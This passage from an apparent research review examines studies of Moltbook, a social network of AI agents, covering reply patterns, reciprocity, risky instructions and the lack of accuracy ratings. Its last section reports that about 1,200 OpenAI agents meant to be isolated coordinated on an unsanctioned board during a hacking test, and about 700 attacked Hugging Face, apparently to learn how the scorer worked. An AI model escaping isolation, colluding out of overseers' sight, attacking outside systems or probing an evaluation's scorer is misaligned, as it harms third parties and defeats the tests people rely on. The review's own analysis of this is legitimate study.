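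*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports the opposite, that feedback did not change what agents wrote and that the content of their posts drifted only modestly. OpenClaw discards most of what an agent reads, which gives some reason to expect little lasting adaptation.

The best comparison from research on people is the training experiment by Ceylan and colleagues, which randomly assigned the rewards participants received. The Moltbook studies only observed upvotes, so they can't establish that rewards change what agents post.

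### A network that works like a broadcast

Agents on Moltbook write a lot but rarely hold conversations. The human figures in this table come from earlier research that Li and Brach and colleagues cite.

| Measure | Moltbook | People |
|---|---|---|
| Comment links between two users that run both ways | 1.1% (Li), 2.9% (Feng and colleagues) | 20% to 30% in typical social networks |
| Comments that answer the post directly | 94.7% (Dube and colleagues) | About 60% on Reddit |

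The reciprocity comparison is loose, since the links in a "typical social network" may be friendships instead of comments. But *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) describes work by Williams and Ferdinand, who compared Moltbook directly with Reddit and Bluesky and also found much lower reciprocity on Moltbook. *Modeling Emotional Dynamics in Agent-to-Agent Interactions on Moltbook* (Hasan and Shahid, 2026) cites another study that found a few hubs with many accounts linked to them, more like a broadcast system than a network of mutual contacts.

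Many of the replies have little substance. Dube and colleagues classed 47.9% of 2.8 million comments as pleasantries, promotion or generic responses, and couldn't assign a topic to another 14.4%. They attribute this largely to the software, which prompts agents to engage but keeps no memory of a conversation for them to build on.

Li found that features of the original post also faded quickly down a reply chain. The half-life was 0.58 reply levels in threads that people had probably started and 0.72 in threads started by autonomous agents, which would leave about 30% and 38% of the original signal after one reply. Only 267 threads were deep enough to analyse. A reply isn't meant to reproduce the post, so these figures don't measure how faithfully agents would copy a claim.

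Popular content on Twitter also came mostly from broadcasts. But that result describes resharing, while Moltbook's flat threads show replies. The reply tree would not record an agent's role in spreading a claim if, as might happen, it read the claim, said nothing in the thread and repeated it elsewhere the next day. In simulated cascades, researchers could count each decision to reshare because the agents had to answer yes or no.

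### Risky instructions and warnings

Agents also post instructions that others could carry out. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, analysed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents. They classed 7,173 posts (18.4%) as likely to prompt action because they contained words such as "run", "use", "should" or "how to".

Replies to these posts were more likely than replies to other posts to contain warnings, and slightly less likely to contain endorsements. Abuse was rare in both groups. Manik and Wang see this as a sign that agents regulate one another without human moderators. Across all posts, though, endorsements were more common than warnings, and most replies contained neither.

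The word list doesn't measure how risky a post is. It would count a post advising agents to use clear titles, but might miss a dangerous suggestion phrased as a personal story. Manik and Wang also identified warnings by keyword, so a reply explaining that something isn't "risky" could count as a warning. They had no data on whether any agent followed the instructions, or whether a warning stopped it.

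The Moltbook study shows only that some agents objected, not that their objections reduced the spread of anything. The closest human equivalent, Community Notes, did reduce the spread of false posts on X. An objection helps an agent that reads the thread before acting, but the software may not save it for the next session.

### No ratings for truth

No study of Moltbook appears to have rated a sample of its posts as true or false. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because without such ratings nobody can tell whether false claims drew more attention or spread further than true ones.

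Two related results do not measure how accurate the agents' posts were. Brach and colleagues trained a language model on Moltbook posts and found that its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell from 36.6% to 18.7%. Training on the same amount of Reddit content also lowered the score, to 21.4%, and a model can get worse at the test without having read any false claims. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* mentions a study that classed 27% of a sample of posts as harmful, but whether a post is harmful does not determine whether it is accurate.

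Many posts would be difficult to rate for accuracy. Dube and colleagues found that 21.3% of posts with an identifiable topic were about AI agents' own identity, abilities or experiences, and fact-checkers can't verify an agent's report that it finds something fascinating. Claims about software, prices or public events would be easier to rate. Researchers could rate a sample of those, remove the templates, and then check how often agents that had probably seen each claim repeated it in a new post. That would be much closer to the Twitter study of true and false news than any study of Moltbook so far.

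### A shared aim among OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board during a test of their hacking abilities. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. These totals don't show whether that aim spread through messages or many agents reached it independently, as similar agents facing the same test might. To find out, researchers would need to know whether each agent adopted the aim before or after first reading about it, and how often similar agents adopted it without access to the board.
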